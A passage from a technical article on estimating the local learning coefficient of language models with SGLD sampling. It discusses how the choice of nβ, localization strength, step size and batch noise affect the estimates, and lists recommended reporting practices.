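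Susceptibilities depend on nβ more strongly than λ̂ does. If the change in the data scales the excess loss by a constant, the covariance is proportional to λ/(nβ)², so doubling nβ divides it by four. Baker and colleagues standardize the values for each head before looking for patterns, which removes a common scale. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to Pythia-14M and groups 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities. Comparing raw susceptibilities between such studies would require the same nβ and the same unit of loss.

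### How far the published samples are from the trained model

Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average increase in loss from the trained model to the sampled ones. The Pythia estimates of Urdshals and colleagues are in the hundreds. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means an average increase of 3.3 nats per token. An estimate of 240 means an increase of 8, which would take a model's loss from 3 to 11, no better than guessing tokens uniformly at random.

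This may explain why the estimates are so small compared with the number of weights. A larger coefficient would require samples that predict even worse. Urdshals and colleagues list these values as a problem and say that the role of temperature isn't fully understood.

Localization can lower the estimates too. At γ = 300 and nβ = 30, a parabolic direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of its full share. If most directions have much lower curvature, the estimate is approximately nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. It would then depend on the size of the curvatures, which should not affect λ.

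Two results suggest that the estimates contain more than this. Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimates for their regression transformer with the sum of the curvatures and found that one sometimes rose while the other fell. But the corresponding threshold for that transformer was only 0.2, so the comparison doesn't settle the question for the Pythia models. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues added random noise of the same size to every weight and measured how much noise it took to raise the loss by 0.5. This amount had no simple relation to the estimated coefficient, so the estimate isn't just a measure of robustness to such noise.

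The language model of Hoogland and colleagues shows what can drive a change in the estimate at low nβ. They split training into five stages at the points where the curve of estimates levels off. We calculated the last column by dividing the change in the estimate by 21.7 and adding the change in test loss.

| Stage | What the model learned | Change in test loss | Change in estimate | Implied change in the samples' average loss |
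|---|---|---|---|---|
| To step 900 | Common pairs of tokens | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| To step 6,500 | Longer common sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
| To step 8,500 | Attending to the previous token | −0.18 | −1.6 | −0.25 |
| To step 17,000 | Continuing patterns from earlier in the text | −0.40 | +8.6 | 0.00 |
| To step 50,000 | No major change found | −0.34 | +1.8 | −0.26 |

In the fourth stage, the trained model's loss fell by 0.40 but the samples' loss didn't fall at all, presumably because the sampler's perturbations destroyed the new ability. The whole increase in the estimate therefore came from the lower loss at w*. The ability may need precisely set weights, which is what a higher coefficient should indicate. Or the samples may be so far from w* that they would lose almost any new ability.

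In the third stage, by contrast, the samples' average loss fell more than the trained model's loss, so the estimate fell. An estimate that only tracked the test loss would have risen. Publishing the loss at w* and the samples' average loss separately would let readers see such differences.

### Should n grow during training?

As data accumulate, a Bayesian posterior becomes sensitive to smaller differences in loss. If the aim is to describe what a Bayesian learner would prefer after the same number of tokens, n should therefore grow with the token count. Estimates that use a fixed nβ can also miss late developments. With λ = 1,000 and nβ = 20,000, the samples have a loss about 0.05 above the minimum, so they may not preserve an ability that improves the loss by only 0.001.

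The disadvantage is that the estimate can change when the network doesn't. Between 100 million and 10 billion tokens, n/log n increases 80-fold. In the slightly wrong model with c = 0.001, a similar increase, from n = 10⁷ to n = 10⁹, moves the estimate from 0.38 to 0.49 even though the weight and true distribution stay the same. For a real network, readers couldn't tell such a change from one caused by learning.

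Other settings would have to change as well. If γ stays the same, the localizing term becomes 80 times weaker relative to the loss. The step size has to shrink by about the same factor to keep the sampler stable. If the checkpoint isn't at a minimum, the term nβG also grows, which can make the estimate fall even if λ rises.

To compare free energies, a researcher can estimate λ at a fixed nβ, without sampling at nβ = n/log n, and then compute nL_n(w*) + λ log n with n set to the number of tokens seen. This assumes that the estimate stays roughly constant as nβ increases to n/log n, which researchers usually can't check for a large model.

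Estimating the coefficient at each checkpoint for the same set of nβ values is more informative. Comparing checkpoints at the same nβ shows how the network changed at a fixed resolution. Raising nβ with each later checkpoint approximates a growing n, up to the largest nβ the sampler can handle.

### Choosing and reporting nβ

For comparing checkpoints, we recommend a fixed nβ, chosen according to how far the sampled loss can rise above the minimum without losing the learning being studied. In the model above, the loss changed by 0.18 to 0.40 in each of the last three stages, so samples with a loss only 0.05 above the minimum should keep most of what the model learned in any of them. If the estimate of λ from a pilot run is about 1,000, then nβ = 1,000/0.05 = 20,000. If the rise in the main run differs from 0.05, nβ needs adjusting before the final estimates.

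N should then be much larger than nβ. If 100 million fresh tokens are equivalent to 10 million independent ones, the relative noise is √(20,000/10⁷), or about 4 percent. The researcher should compute the loss on the same text at w* and at the sampled weights. Urdshals and colleagues computed the loss at w* from 256 sequences. If the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the loss at w* is about 0.02. An error of that size changes the estimate by less than 1 at nβ = 30, but by almost 400 at nβ = 20,000 unless the errors in the two losses cancel.

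Minibatch noise limits nβ too. In a direction with curvature h, let c = εnβh, where ε is the step size. SGLD is stable only if c is below 4. For a correct model and a batch of B independent tokens, the variance that the batch adds to each step, relative to that of the injected noise, is

cnβ/(4B).

With B = 65,536 and c = 1, this ratio is 0.08 at nβ = 20,000 but 21 at nβ = 5.4 million. Reducing it to 0.1 at nβ = 5.4 million would require a c of about 0.005. The sampler would then need about 400 steps to settle in the steepest direction, and 400,000 in a direction with a thousandth of that curvature. At nβ = 20,000 and c = 1, it would need about 2 steps and 2,000 steps, respectively. Even this moderate setting therefore needs longer chains than the 100 to 200 steps in the published work.

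To find out how much the choice matters, one can repeat the estimate at several values of nβ, such as 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, for an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. γ should stay fixed, while the step size shrinks as nβ grows. There are several possible results:

- If the estimate stays roughly constant, the loss follows a single power law over that range, and the exact nβ isn't important.
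- If the estimate grows in proportion to nβ, the samples' average loss isn't responding to nβ. The localizing term or the length of the chain is determining how far they go.
- If the estimate grows more slowly, the exponent may be changing, or more directions may be escaping the localizing term. Repeating the sweep with a smaller γ would help to distinguish these.
- If the estimate falls and turns negative, the sampler is probably finding lower losses than the one at w*. Running the same chain without injected noise would show how much the loss can fall.

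The sweep also tests whether temperature confounds comparisons between a model's checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues hypothesize that it doesn't, so they keep the settings fixed for each model. Their hypothesis is more plausible if the checkpoints have the same order at every nβ. If the order changes, the result of a comparison holds only for a particular range of losses.

Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so each estimate uses the same batches and injected noise. This made their curves smoother without changing the overall shape. Resetting the seed removes random differences between checkpoints but not errors they share, so a smooth curve isn't evidence that the values are accurate.

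Researchers who publish an estimate should report nβ as a number, since neither n nor β is enough alone. They should also report whether the loss is per token or per sequence, how many tokens and distinct documents the sampler used, and whether the model had been trained on them. Readers also need γ, the step size, the batch size, the number and length of the chains, and the two average losses. Users of devinterp, a Python library for these estimates, should report the library's version and the nβ it used, because the default settings may differ between versions.
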